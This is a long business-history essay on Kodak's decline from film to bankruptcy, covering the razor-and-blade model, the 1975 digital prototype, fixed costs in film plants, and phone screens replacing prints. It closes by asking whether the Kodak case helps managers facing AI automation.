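# The Kodak case and whether it applies to companies facing AI automation

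## Kodak's rise and fall, and the lesson usually drawn from it

The Eastman Kodak Company, of Rochester, New York, dominated amateur photography for more than a century. George Eastman founded it in 1880. It sold cameras, film, and the chemicals and paper used to make prints. In the 1980s it employed more than 145,000 people. Then digital cameras, and later phones, let most people take pictures without film, and the company filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. It survives as a much smaller firm that mainly supplies commercial printers.

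Most managers know Kodak for its failure. It has become the standard example of an incumbent (a company already established in a market when a new technology arrives) that responded badly. Whether it deserves that role depends a good deal on how it made its money.

### Cheap cameras, profitable film

In the 1870s an amateur photographer carried 40 to 70 pounds of equipment, including a tripod, glass plates and a dark tent, and mixed corrosive chemicals on the spot. Eastman replaced the glass plates with rolls of film. His first Kodak camera, in 1888, came loaded with enough film for 100 pictures. When the film was used up, the owner mailed the whole camera to Kodak, which sent back the prints and the reloaded camera. Kodak advertised it with the slogan "You press the button, we do the rest."

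That camera cost $25. Kodak had a $5 model by 1895 and a $1 model by 1900. A labourer then earned about $1.50 a day, according to *Profile of Kodak*, a University of Michigan teaching case (Moore, 2010). At that wage, the price fell from more than two weeks' pay to less than a day's.

Eastman had a reason to keep cutting the camera's price: each camera sold also brought Kodak a customer for film. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), a history of the company's attempts to renew itself, quotes him on this. If only the camera earned a profit, there would be no point in selling twice as many for the same total profit. But he thought each camera was "good for at least twenty spools" of film before it wore out, and that the film would earn at least as much as the camera, probably more. Kodak could therefore halve its profit on each camera, sell twice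 as many, and earn the same total from cameras while gaining twice as many film customers.

This is the consumables model, in which a company sells a device cheaply to earn high profits on what the device uses up. It is better known as the razor-and-blade model, after Gillette, though Kodak used it first. The model's great appeal is that profit depends on use. A family that had owned the same camera for ten years still paid Kodak whenever it photographed a birthday or holiday.

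Kodak made money on film and also on the chemicals and paper for developing and printing it. Shops earned money on developing and printing too, and they benefited from repeat visits. Harvard's *Did Kodak Ignore the Digital Revolution?*, a business student's essay, describes how a customer came in to buy a roll, returned to drop it off and returned again to collect the prints. Each visit was a chance to sell something else. Retailers therefore had little reason to want cameras that didn't use film.

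For most of the twentieth century, few companies could challenge Kodak. According to a case study for the Barcelona School of Management (Kılıç, Hatem and colleagues, 2013), Kodak had 90% of American film sales and 85% of camera sales during its dominance. The profits paid for research, on which Kodak spent 5 to 6% of sales for decades, and that research kept its film ahead of competitors'. In the 1930s its laboratories produced the first commercial colour film for amateurs. Kodak sold it for the next 80 years, and for 50 of them no competitor matched its quality. Kodak was already operating on a large scale in 1922, when it made 147,000 miles of motion picture film and used a twelfth of all the silver mined in the United States for that product alone.

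### A timeline

Most of the dates and figures below come from Vinokurova and Kapoor. The source for the 1975 prototype is *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (Shih, 2016), an article by a former Kodak senior vice president. The source for the 1990 and 1991 launches is *Eastman Kodak's Quest for a Digital Future* (Grant, 2018), a case in a widely used strategy textbook.

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
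| 1880 | Eastman begins selling photographic plates |
| 1888 | First Kodak camera, at $25 |
| 1900 | First $1 camera |
| 1930 | Kodak joins the Dow Jones Industrial Average |
| 1975 | Kodak builds the first digital camera, a prototype |
| 1980s | More than 145,000 employees; 2% of all industrial research and development in the US |
| 1988 | Kodak buys the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion |
| 1990–91 | Photo CD, a system for storing pictures on disc, then Kodak's first digital camera for sale |
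| 1994–96 | Kodak sells its drug and copier businesses to concentrate on photography |
| 1996 | Market value above $26 billion |
| 1999 | Worldwide sales of digital cameras, from all makers, reach 1 million a year |
| 2001 | Film sales begin to fall |
| Mid-2000s | Kodak holds the top market share in digital cameras |
| January 2012 | Kodak files for bankruptcy |
| 2013 | Kodak leaves bankruptcy |

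Kodak's decline was slower than people often remember. In 1996, twenty-one years after the prototype, it was still one of the most valuable companies in America. Film sales first fell twenty-six years after the prototype, and the collapse took eleven years. By the mid-2000s Kodak was selling more digital cameras than anyone else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it ignored them.

### Kodak since the bankruptcy

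Kodak filed in 2012 under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. It emerged the following year, smaller and, according to Printing Impressions' *Despite Mainstream Media Reports, 133-Year-Old Kodak Plans to Remain a ‘Going Concern’*, "more focused on the commercial and package printing markets."

For a few days in August 2025, Kodak looked as if it might fail a second time. In its second-quarter results, Kodak (2025) disclosed "substantial doubt" about its ability to continue as a going concern, meaning a business that can expect to meet its obligations. Roytburg (2025), in *Kodak's corporate doom*, reported for Fortune that the company was warning investors "it may cease operations." The warning had a narrower cause: $477 million of outstanding term loans. Kodak meant to repay a large part of them with surplus money from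 its American pension plan and refinance the rest. It did not fully control either step, so under US accounting rules it could not treat the repayment plan as "probable", and without that plan it could not show that it would be able to pay.

Within days Kodak (2025) answered that the reports were inaccurate and it had no plans to close or file for bankruptcy. It turned out to be right. The pension surplus was about $600 million, up from the $500 million it had expected, and in November Kodak (2025) declared the going-concern conditions "fully resolved." Kodak still had a net loss of $128 million in 2025 on revenue of $1.069 billion, but it attributed the swing from the previous year's profit mainly to the one-off cost of ending the pension plan and the tax on the surplus.

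By late 2026 the company was stable and modestly profitable. For the third quarter Kodak (2026) reported revenue of $276 million, up 3% from a year earlier, net income of $21 million and $317 million in cash. It had repaid another $101 million of its loans since January. But its operations neither produced nor consumed cash over the first nine months of the year. Management also acknowledged in Kodak's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the securities regulator, that in recent years the company had not consistently generated cash without financing or one-off transactions like the pension surplus.

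Just over half of Kodak's revenue in 2025 came from what it calls prepress, which is mostly aluminium plates that carry the image in offset printing, along with the machines that put the image on them. Printers need new plates for every print run, so Kodak still depends largely on a consumable, as it did with film. It employs about 3,500 people, roughly one for every forty it employed in the 1980s.

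Kodak also still makes film for still cameras and cinema. Film is part of its Advanced Materials and Chemicals division, whose revenue grew 21% in the third quarter of 2026 while print revenue fell 7%. By Kodak's own measure of operating earnings, the division made $21 million in the quarter and the much larger print business made $1 million. Kodak also took in $9 million, nearly all of it profit, from licensing its name for products such as cameras, batteries and clothing. Film survived the collapse of its mass market as a specialised product, and Kodak now employs a small fraction of its former workforce.

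### The standard lesson

In the usual account of the failure, Kodak built the first digital camera in 1975, but its managers held it back because they saw that a camera without film would eat into their most profitable product. On this account, they did so because they thought Kodak was in the business of selling film, when its customers wanted pictures and the memories in them. Other companies sold digital cameras instead, and by the time Kodak committed itself to digital photography, it was too late. A Forbes column published four days after the bankruptcy filing, which the Harvard student quotes, faulted the company for believing that it was "in the film business instead of the story telling business."

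The advice to managers is therefore to define their business by the customer's need rather than by the product, an idea that goes back to the marketing scholar Theodore Levitt, and to be willing to compete with their own products. A reader who commented on the student's essay drew the second lesson, saying that a company should cannibalise its own business before someone else does.

Cannibalisation is the loss of sales of a company's old product to its own new one, and the fear of it needn't be stupid. Take some invented numbers. A digital camera earns its maker $20, and the person who buys it would otherwise have bought enough film to earn Kodak $50. A newcomer that sells the camera is $20 better off. Kodak, selling the same camera to the same person, is $30 worse off. The calculation changes once the customer is going to buy somebody's digital camera in any case. The $50 is then gone whatever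 Kodak does, and it may as well have the $20. The standard lesson is really a claim about timing, that Kodak went on doing the first sum after the second had become the right one. (Even the second leaves it with $20 where it used to have $50, which is a problem that no amount of boldness removes.)

Economists have studied this disincentive since the 1960s. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey*, an academic study of the company's digital efforts, lists it among the recognised causes of inertia, which is when successful organisations tend to keep their routines, beliefs and investments even though conditions have changed. Other causes include routines that favour the existing technology and habits of thought that managers carry over from the old business. The study calls Kodak "a canonical example" of a dominant firm failing when its industry changed.

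The standard lesson has respectable theory behind it, but it is weaker as history. Shih, who was at Kodak at the time, thinks that people often mischaracterise it as a company whose managers recognised the threat too late. Vinokurova and Kapoor find the inertia explanation "somewhat at odds" with Kodak's decades of heavy spending on digital imaging, copiers and drugs. In 1991 copiers and drugs together made up more than two-fifths of Kodak's sales, so the company was not focused only on film. Even if its managers saw digital photography coming, invested in it in good time and described their business in the right terms, they could still have found nothing as profitable as film had been.

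### Kodak in the classroom

Business schools were teaching Kodak's story well before the company went bankrupt. Harvard Business School published the best-known case, *Kodak and the Digital Revolution* by Giovanni Gavetti, Rebecca Henderson and Simona Giorgi, in November 2004. A teaching case of this kind describes a company's situation up to a decision and leaves the decision to the class. This one ends in early 2003, with Kodak's revenue falling and the outcome still unknown.

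*Kodak and the Digital Revolution* (Davies, 2007) lists questions that Michael Davies gave his technology strategy students at MIT to prepare. They had to explain why Kodak had led in film for so long and how the structure of the digital business differed. They also had to judge how well Kodak responded when Sony showed its Mavica electronic camera in 1981, and whether the strategy of George Fisher, chief executive from 1994, had succeeded. Other questions were whether digital imaging would replace film and, if so, how long that would take. The last was "what do you think Kodak should do now?" Davies was still teaching the case in 2009.

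Moore's Michigan case sets the decision in the autumn of 2009. Antonio Perez, by then the chief executive, has just received third-quarter results, and both earnings and the share price are falling. Its first paragraph includes the question "What should he do?"

These questions are better than the standard lesson would suggest. None of them assumes that Kodak failed to see the change coming, and a student who takes the one about industry structure seriously will soon wonder whether any digital strategy could have replaced the profit on film. The 2018 edition of Grant's textbook case instead opens with the bankruptcy of January 19, 2012, so readers know how the story ends and will naturally look for the mistake. But its first paragraph also quotes Fisher, Kodak's chief executive, announcing in 1994, "We are not in the photographic business," which shows that he had tried to redefine the company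 eighteen years before it failed.

### From film to AI

The reports of Kodak's closure in August 2025 prompted new warnings about today's technology companies. In a MoneyWeek column that month, *The rise and fall of Kodak is a lesson for the tech giants*, Lynn compared Kodak's old hold on photography with Google's on search and ChatGPT's on AI, and warned that Apple, Amazon and Meta were "only one misjudgement away from the same fate." He advised companies to expect radical change and diversify early. But he also thought Kodak could have survived only by becoming a maker of mobile phones, which he called "an impossible task." These views are hard to reconcile, because if no decision could have saved Kodak, its fall was not the result of a misjudgement that other companies can learn to avoid.

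In its August 2026 results, Kodak (2026) warned that its own performance could suffer if it failed to "effectively anticipate technology and industry trends, including related to artificial intelligence." This is standard legal language, and the same list covers wars and the price of aluminium, so it shows little about what Kodak's managers expect. But it does show that worrying publicly about missing AI has become routine, even for a company that makes printing plates.

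Digital photography threatened companies that sold film and a few related products, which limits its usefulness as a comparison for AI. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that most industries can use and that keeps improving. It is unlikely to affect law firms, call centres, software companies and chemical plants in the same way.

If an accounting firm uses AI to prepare tax returns in half the time, its costs fall and its clients still pay it for the returns. This is productivity automation, technology that lets a company make the same product or service with less labour or at lower cost. If the clients can instead give their papers to an AI system and get a correct return without the firm, the firm faces a pivotal change, one that removes customers' reason to buy what a company sells or removes the profit in selling it. The same AI model could be behind both, and the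 firm could face the first for some years and then the second. Film manufacturers faced a pivotal change. Managers of other companies need to know which of the two they are facing, and what evidence would show it, before they can use the Kodak case to decide what to do about AI.

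## How digital photography removed the profit from film

Kodak lost its profits on film, and then the profits it hoped would replace them, in four steps. First, dozens of companies could make digital cameras, while very few could make colour film. Second, the new cameras used no film. Third, the film plants could become unprofitable while many people still wanted film. Fourth, phones replaced the paper prints that Kodak had planned to rely on after film. The steps overlapped by years, but it helps to consider them separately because a faster move into digital cameras would have helped with some much more than others.

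### Cameras from parts that anyone could buy

Colour film was extremely hard to make. A plant coated 60-inch-wide rolls of plastic with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, each at a precise thickness, while the plastic moved at 300 feet a minute. Workers spliced each new roll onto the last without stopping the line, then cut the film to size and packaged it. They did all of this in the dark. Shih counts only two competitors, Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert, with enough expertise and scale to challenge Kodak seriously. These companies had refined the process over many decades, so even a well-funded newcomer would have lacked the knowledge.

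A digital camera depends on an image sensor, a chip that turns light into electrical signals, and on other semiconductor parts. Chipmakers were already improving the underlying technology for computers and communications equipment, and they sold parts to anyone. The parts were also modular, so buyers could use them without understanding how they worked inside. According to Shih, a good engineer could buy all the parts and build a camera.

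By the end of 1998, more than 70 firms had entered the digital camera market, with over 250 models, according to an industry description quoted by Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) in *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*, an earlier draft of their history. Worldwide sales had not yet reached a million cameras a year, so the average model sold fewer than 4,000 a year.

Kodak might have tried to make its money from parts instead. It invented some important ones, including the colour filter array, which nearly every colour image sensor now uses. In *Winning the Right Game*, a book on business strategy, Adner (2021) suggests that Kodak could have become a dominant maker of sensors, a business in which Sony earns billions. He cites Kodak's more than 1,100 patents in sensors and image processing. But a company that can invent a sensor can't necessarily manufacture millions of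 them cheaply, and Shih thinks Kodak had little hope of competing as a volume supplier. Sony was already an electronics company, and it went into sensors early to support its video cameras. An earlier start might have helped Kodak, but as a film company it would still have had to learn to make chips.

Even electronics companies suffered when their products became modular. Sony led the market in colour televisions with its Trinitron sets until flat panels and standard chips made televisions much easier to design. *Disruption Through Complements* (Adner and Lieberman, 2021) describes a similar process in personal computers. IBM dominated the early market, but its competitors gained access to the same Microsoft operating system and Intel processors, and computers became more alike. Computer sales continued to grow for years, but the companies that assembled the machines kept little of the profit.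 Digital cameras followed the same pattern in the early 2000s.

### A camera that used no film

Film sales had always made up for Kodak's thin profits on cameras. Digital camera owners bought no film and could reuse the memory card for free, so Kodak earned nothing more from picture-taking after it sold the camera.

Kodak could therefore lead the camera market and still lose most of its income from cameras. It had the largest share of the American market in 2004 and 2005, but Vinokurova and Kapoor record that its digital photography business did not break even until 2003. By then, heavy price competition was already reducing its margins.

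Gary DiCamillo, who ran the instant-film company Polaroid, saw the same problem in 1997. "I think there's revenue there, but I am not sure about profit," he said of digital photography. He thought the business model would fail without something that customers had to keep buying, and he expected Polaroid, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard all to be in deep trouble if people stopped wanting prints. Kodak's managers similarly feared that, at worst, digital photography would turn out to be an ordinary consumer electronics business with lean margins, while Kodak's costs had developed around film.

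By 2011 Kodak was selling fewer cameras on purpose. In its second-quarter results, Kodak (2011) attributed an 8% fall in its consumer digital group's revenue to "planned lower sales of digital cameras", part of a strategy of accepting slower growth for better profits. This would have made no sense in the film era, when people who bought cameras went on to buy film.

Kodak did make money from its digital patents, because it had invented early and other companies needed its inventions for their own cameras and phones. Adner reports that Samsung paid $550 million and LG paid $414 million for access to a single patent. But licence fees are a poor substitute for film sales, because they depend on a few large negotiations and don't rise each time somebody takes a picture.

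### Why film plants could not shrink cheaply

Kodak still had its film business, and a company can survive for a long time on a declining product if its costs decline too. But film plants had high fixed costs, which stay the same however much a factory makes.

A hypothetical plant sells film for 10 a roll. Materials and other variable costs, which rise with output, are 2 a roll, and fixed costs are 400 a year. Each roll contributes 8 towards the fixed costs, and whatever remains after those costs is profit.

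| Rolls sold | Contribution at 8 a roll | Fixed cost | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| 75 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 60 | 480 | 400 | 80 |
| 50 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 40 | 320 | 400 | −80 |

When sales fall by half, to 50 rolls, the profit disappears, even though the remaining customers still pay five times the film's variable cost. As sales decline, the same percentage drop in sales also removes a larger share of the remaining profit. In the second quarter of 2011, revenue in Kodak's film and photofinishing group fell by 14%. A 14% drop in sales would cut the invented plant's profit by 28% if it were selling 100 rolls, and by 84% if it were selling 60.

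The owner could raise the price. If the plant sold 50 rolls, it would have to charge 18 per roll instead of 10 to earn the old profit of 400. Some of the remaining customers would then leave, and the owner would have to raise the price again. Shih calls this a death spiral.

A real film plant was harder to shrink than this one, because it made many kinds of film and all of them had a limited shelf life. Shih remembers when a year's sales of one type fell below a single production roll. Kodak had no good option. A full roll would yield more film than it could sell in a year, and the unsold film would be ageing. A shorter run would use a larger share of its time and materials on setup. Smaller machines would need new investment, which nobody could justify for a shrinking product. If Kodak dropped the film, the photographers who used it, especially professionals, might go digital, leaving the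 plant with even less volume to spread its costs over.

For a while, sales to cinemas hid the problem. Theatres needed film copies of every movie, and making them covered a huge proportion of the factory overhead. Suppose 40 of the hypothetical plant's original 100 rolls had gone to theatres and 60 to consumers. Consumer sales could then fall by two-thirds, to 20, and the plant would still earn 80. But if theatres also switched to digital projection and their orders dropped to 10, the plant would lose 160. Shih writes that when theatres did switch, Kodak couldn't cut costs fast enough to keep up.

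In 2006, Kodak closed film factories around the world and cut 27,000 jobs, according to Adner. But leaving film early, as some critics wanted, would have meant giving up billions of dollars in profits before Kodak had anything to replace them.

### How phone screens replaced prints

Kodak hoped that printing would replace film as its source of profit. People were taking far more pictures than before, so a company could do very well by earning a little on even a small share of them. Ink was also very profitable. Adner cites a 2018 BBC ranking that put black printer ink, at $2,700 a gallon, eighth among the world's most expensive liquids. Analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers advised that Kodak needed its own inkjet technology because ink cartridges were among the few products with margins that "rival those of film."

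Kodak's strongest printing business was in shops, where customers printed their digital pictures at self-service kiosks. In 2004 Kodak was the world's leading supplier of these machines and took in $400 million from them. The following year it replaced Fujifilm in 4,859 Walgreens drugstores. Walmart, Target and other chains followed, and by 2007 Kodak had 90,000 kiosks in the United States. A standard print cost 39 to 49 cents. One small retailer reported selling 200,000 prints a year from four kiosks, which at those prices comes to between $78,000 and $98,000 from a few square feet of floor. For retailers and Kodak, this looked much like the old film business, because profit depended on how much customers printed.

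Kodak depended on people continuing to want prints. Adner's explanation of why they stopped begins with complements, which are products that make another product more valuable. Cameras were a complement to photo printing because the more pictures people took, the more they had to print. Companies naturally welcome improvements in their complements, but a complement can improve so much that it replaces the product it used to support, which Adner calls value inversion.

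To show how this happened to Kodak, he divides what the company offered its customers into four parts: taking the picture, producing the image, viewing it and sharing it. He then follows each through four generations of technology.

| Generation | Taking | Producing | Viewing | Sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film | Film camera | Photo lab | Paper print | Duplicate print |
| Digital camera | Camera with a memory card | Digital printer and ink | Paper print | Duplicate print or email |
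| Camera phone | Phone | Digital printer and ink | Paper print | Duplicate print or email |
| Smartphone | Phone with a better screen and more memory | No longer necessary | Screen | Screen |

The move from film to digital cameras badly hurt film sales and photo labs, but people still looked at their pictures on paper. Email even seemed likely to increase printing, since relatives who received a picture might print it too. Kodak bought Ofoto, a website for storing and sharing photos, in 2001 partly for this reason. Early camera phones hurt camera makers but were good for companies that sold prints, because people now had a camera with them all the time.

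The screen on digital cameras also helped Kodak sell prints at first. It let people frame a picture without squinting through a viewfinder, so they took more and better pictures. Apple introduced the iPhone, with its large touch screen, in 2007, and within a few years a picture on a phone looked about as good as a print. The phone also held more pictures than a shelf of albums. People could look at their photos on the device that had taken them and share them on social networks without making copies, so they no longer needed most prints.

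Most improvements in phones did not reduce the demand for prints. Better image processing produced more pictures worth printing. More detailed sensors improved prints up to about six megapixels, by Adner and Lieberman's estimate, and beyond that made little difference except to posters. A manager had good reason to welcome these improvements, but would have been wrong to welcome better screens, which reduced the need to print.

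Kodak's bankruptcy differs from the kind of disruption popularized by Clayton Christensen, a Harvard professor, in which incumbents lose to a product that starts out worse or cheaper and improves until it is good enough. Kodak's managers could watch for cheap printers, but Apple wasn't selling a printer or trying to enter the photo paper market. In an interview for Tuck School of Business' *Ecosystem Disruption*, Adner calls Kodak's bankruptcy "unintended, collateral damage from a broader trend."

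Adner thinks managers can learn to see such a reversal coming. He suggests they imagine each complement becoming ten times better and ten times cheaper, and ask whether they would still be happy. Kodak had a clue in its own digital picture frames, small screens that displayed photos without printing them. For a time it led that market, which grew in the United States from $180 million in 2006 to $904 million in 2010. But the test is much easier to apply when one already knows that screens were the threat. Adner acknowledges that people had predicted a paperless world for decades while continuing to print.

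### Did Kodak succeed in digital printing?

Adner believes that Kodak mastered digital printing and failed anyway. Besides the kiosks, he cites its rise to fourth place in inkjet printers by 2010, alongside Hewlett-Packard, Lexmark and Canon. Shih, who had left Kodak before it launched its printers, describes the inkjet business as a failure. He says Kodak spent heavily to compete against well-established companies and left the market after filing for bankruptcy.

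The sources are partly discussing different businesses, retail kiosks and home printers. The kiosks drew on strengths Kodak already had, including its relationships with retailers, its skill in image processing and its own printing technology. Shih's points about inkjet don't count against the kiosks. Kodak launched its home printers only in 2007, the year the iPhone came out, and its fourth place in that market doesn't show that it made money there.

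Kodak's printer pricing made that harder. It reversed the usual consumables model by charging about $50 more than competitors for the printer and about half as much for the ink. Kodak hoped to attract people who printed a lot and would use twice as much ink as the median customer. At half the price, such a person would bring in only about as much ink revenue as a competitor's median customer, and Kodak would have to supply twice the ink. Cheap ink gave buyers a real reason to switch to a newcomer, but Kodak had entered the business for the margin on ink and was now giving much of it away. Financial analysts doubted that people would pay more at the start to save money later, and that a niche strategy could work in a business that needed large volumes.

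Kodak's revenue from consumer inkjet printers and ink grew by 48% in the second quarter of 2011, about half a year before the bankruptcy. This growth is hard to reconcile with Adner's claim that the market for digital printing collapsed. Revenue can rise because a company sells more printers, even if each owner prints fewer photos, so phones may already have been hurting the business in a way this figure doesn't show. Still, the inkjet business was growing quickly and was not yet a source of cash, so it is hard to argue that screens had destroyed it by 2011.

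Adner and Shih come close to each other's views. Adner writes that Kodak "squandered a fortune" on its printers, and Shih lists among Kodak's mistakes that its managers did not fully recognise what digital imaging would do to photo printing. Their accounts fit together well enough if Adner's claim of success applies to the kiosks and to market share, and not to profits from home printers. Kodak entered the inkjet market late and at great expense, and had little time to earn the money back before phones reduced the need for prints. Shih's account explains why the printers had not paid off by 2011, while Adner's gives reason to doubt that a few more years would have helped.

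### What a faster move could have changed

If Kodak had pushed digital cameras much harder in the 1990s, it would have found few buyers at first, since digital cameras did not outsell film cameras until 2002. It might have gained more experience, more patents and a longer lead over its competitors, and it could have sold more cameras before smartphones arrived. But it could not have stopped chipmakers from selling the same parts to other companies.

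Digital pictures also used no film, and Kodak could not have changed that. When the company filed for bankruptcy, experts at RIT, a university in Kodak's home city of Rochester, argued that even if it had moved to digital faster, it would probably have made its cameras abroad. They said it would also have had to become much leaner to survive on the profit margins of digital products.

Moving customers to digital faster could have made things worse for the film plants. The plants would have lost volume sooner, and in the invented example each lost roll reduces profit by 8. Kodak could perhaps have limited its spending on new film equipment earlier, because a factory is easier to shrink once the company has written off its equipment. It could have done this regardless of what it did about cameras.

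Phones would have arrived whatever Kodak did, and they hurt cameras as much as prints. Vinokurova and Kapoor write that the iPhone left most people with no need for a separate camera and gave them a way to share pictures without printing them. A company that had committed entirely to digital cameras in 1995 would have had some good years and then lost that market too. An earlier start in home printers looks more promising. Ten more years of ink sales before the iPhone might have been worth a great deal, although Kodak would have had to win them from Hewlett-Packard. After interviewing 23 former Kodak employees, Vinokurova and Kapoor concluded that even with hindsight it is unclear whether, or how, the company could have survived the transition.

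### How the cash ran out

From 2007 Kodak was spending heavily both to build up its inkjet business and to close down its old film operations. That year it sold its medical-imaging business for $2.35 billion to concentrate on digital products. The sale brought in cash but removed a source of earnings that did not depend on photographs.

By the middle of 2011, Kodak made nearly three-quarters of its revenue from digital products and services ($1.089 billion of $1.485 billion in second-quarter sales). But it kept little of this revenue, as its third-quarter accounts show in comparing the first nine months of 2011 with the same months of 2010 (Kodak, 2011). Gross profit here is sales minus the direct cost of products and services.

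| First nine months, $ million | 2010 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total sales | 5,225 | 4,269 |
| Income from licensing and royalties | 810 | 40 |
| Gross profit | 1,570 | 543 |
| Gross profit without licensing | 760 | 503 |

Kodak set no direct costs against licensing income in its accounts, so all of it counted as gross profit. Licensing made up more than half of gross profit in 2010, and its near disappearance the next year accounted for three-quarters of the fall in gross profit. Everything else Kodak sold in those nine months of 2011, from film to printing plates, brought in $4.2 billion, with a gross profit of about 12 cents on the dollar. Kodak had to pay for research, sales staff, administration and interest out of that.

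Patent income is irregular, and another large deal might have given Kodak more time. But Adner writes that after spending on printers, Kodak no longer had enough capital to defend its patents properly. Vinokurova and Kapoor trace the bankruptcy to severe cash shortfalls, caused by trying to finance the struggling inkjet business while paying to shut down film.

Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. It announced that it had secured $950 million to finance its American operations during the proceedings, and that it planned to raise cash from patents it did not need and settle old obligations. It stopped selling home printers, and its British pension plan took over the consumer film business.

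## What Kodak's managers foresaw and what they missed

Kodak's managers expected digital cameras to replace film, and by 1978 the company had forecasts that put the change in roughly the right decade. It spent heavily on digital research and sold some of the best early products. The standard lesson is still partly right, because managers held back products that might hurt the film business. But their costliest mistake was misjudging how long people would keep wanting prints.

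### Incentives, routines and beliefs

Researchers usually trace inertia to a company's incentives, its routines or its managers' beliefs. Incentives cause inertia when a company fears cannibalising its own sales, and shareholders can make this worse. Vinokurova and Kapoor cite Mary Benner's 2010 study of digital photography and internet telephony, which argues that securities analysts tend to be sceptical when incumbents invest in disruptive technologies. In 1992 Ty Govatos, one of Kodak's analysts, described its work on electronic photography as a "10-year panic" that was costing $200 million to $400 million a year in operating losses. Kodak kept spending, so pressure from analysts can't have been decisive.

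The routines that make large organisations reliable year after year are also hard to change. Vinokurova and Kapoor quote the sociologists Hannan and Freeman, who define an organisation as having high inertia when it reorganises much more slowly than its surroundings change. By that definition, slowness is a problem only if a company's market is changing faster. Kodak's film sales did not fall until 2001, so being slow was much less dangerous for it in the 1980s than twenty years later.

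Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) examined beliefs through an in-depth case study of Polaroid in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*. They argue that managers' understanding of the world directed their search for new opportunities, and so shaped what the company learned to do. In *Technology & Strategy*, the slides for his MIT course, Davies quotes the Polaroid view that in photography "all the money is in the software", meaning film. Polaroid had good reason to think so, since its sales had grown 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s.

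Kodak made its money the same way, so its managers may well have also believed that digital cameras would be a poor way to make money. That belief turned out to be largely true. Blaming Kodak's fall on its managers' beliefs requires finding a false belief that led them to spend money in the wrong place.

Lucas and Goh (2009) subtitled their article *How Kodak missed the digital photography revolution*, and *Missed Moments*, a history thesis from Buffalo State, also argues that the company missed its chance to develop its digital camera technology. In the popular version of the story, that chance came in 1975.

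### The first digital camera

That year a 24-year-old Kodak engineer, Steve Sasson, built the first portable digital camera. According to the headline of Digital Camera World's *Kodak didn’t want you to see this and kept this revolutionary camera*, the company kept it secret for 25 years. PetaPixel's *What Kodak Said About Digital Photography in 1975* (2017) says executives couldn't see the technology's potential. The most famous line comes from Sasson, who told a reporter that management's reaction was "that's cute — but don't tell anyone about it". The quote appeared in a New York Times story that The Bulletin also ran, as *At Kodak, some old things are new again* (2008).

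Sasson's longer accounts are less dramatic. The fullest is a lecture he gave at the University of Virginia School of Medicine (2019). His supervisor, Gareth Lloyd, had asked him to get a charge-coupled device, a new kind of light-sensitive chip, and see whether he could do something useful with it. Kodak had not set out to build a digital camera. Sasson had part-time help from two technicians and no budget beyond the chip, and he took the lens from a movie camera. The finished camera weighed eight and a half pounds, recorded 10,000 black-and-white pixels and took 23 seconds to store a picture on a cassette, which a separate machine then displayed on a television.

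Sasson demonstrated the camera at more than a dozen meetings of managers in 1976. He titled the demonstration "Film-less Photography". In *We Had No Idea*, a post on Kodak's blog, he ranks that among the most insensitive choices of title ever. After he photographed people in the room and showed their faces on the screen, they asked why anyone would want to look at pictures on a television, how people would store them, and what an electronic album would look like. They also asked what would happen to the photofinishers, the businesses that sold and developed Kodak's film. They reacted badly when Sasson suggested that photofinishers could sell batteries.

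Sasson had tried to make the idea seem less strange by comparing the camera to a pocket calculator, which cost about $400, and the playback machine to an early Apple computer board, which cost about $700. One marketing manager added the two prices and asked why they were discussing a $1,100 product that took far worse pictures than a $35 Instamatic, and Sasson had no answer.

Kodak applied for a patent on the camera in 1977 and received it in December 1978. Patents are public, so the camera was not a secret, although Kodak disclosed nothing else about it until 2001. The fact-checking site Snopes says Kodak decided not to produce the camera largely because it was impractical and not ready for the market. This seems right, because the prototype recorded a two-hundredth of the pixels that Sasson, its inventor, thought consumers would need.

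Kodak's managers paid for electronic research but worried about what its success would do to film. When Gareth Lloyd asked Douglass Harvey, the head of their division, whether Sasson should continue, Harvey answered, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." Vinokurova and Kapoor, who report the exchange, think it was typical.

### How good were the forecasts?

The managers kept asking Sasson when digital cameras would be good enough for consumers. He explains his estimate in an interview for PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*. Kodak's research laboratories told him that two million pixels in colour would match 110 film, the worst format he could think of. His camera had 10,000 pixels, so he needed 200 times as many. He then applied Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. A 200-fold increase takes between seven and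 eight doublings, or about 15 years, and he told the managers it would take 15 to 20.

According to the 2022 draft of Vinokurova and Kapoor's history, Kodak's planners expected as early as 1978 that digital technology would replace film sometime in the 2000s. The published 2025 article does not repeat this. In the mid and late 1990s, people inside the company were still uncertain exactly when the change would happen.

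The best-known forecast came from Vince Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence. *How Kodak Failed* (2018), a reprint of a Forbes article by Chunka Mui, retells his account. In 1981, around the time Sony showed an electronic camera, one of Kodak's largest photofinishing customers asked Barabba whether to worry about digital photography. With the chief executive's support, he studied the technologies and how quickly people would probably adopt them. He concluded that digital photography could replace film, but that Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare.

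| Year | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | Sasson: consumers will have digital cameras in 15 to 20 years | Apple began selling a consumer camera made by Kodak in 1994, after 18 years |
| 1978 | Kodak's planners: digital will replace film in the 2000s | Digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002 |
| 1981 | Barabba: Kodak has about ten years to prepare | Film sales began to fall in 2001, after 20 years |

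The Barabba story, which Mui tells to show how long Kodak stayed "in denial", is better evidence that the company's leaders had a clear warning and had helped pay for it. In public they were more dismissive. That same year, 1981, a Kodak general manager, John Robertson, said electronic cameras didn't meet amateurs' needs because of their cost, size and quality, among other reasons. That was a fair description of the cameras of the time, and it would be a mistake to treat it as Kodak's forecast.

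Barabba's estimate of ten years was also too short. A company that relied on it and had factories ready to make consumer digital cameras in 1991 would have waited another decade for most of its customers. Sony was too optimistic about price. It estimated about $660 when it showed the Mavica in 1981, but charged $4,000 when the camera reached the United States in 1987.

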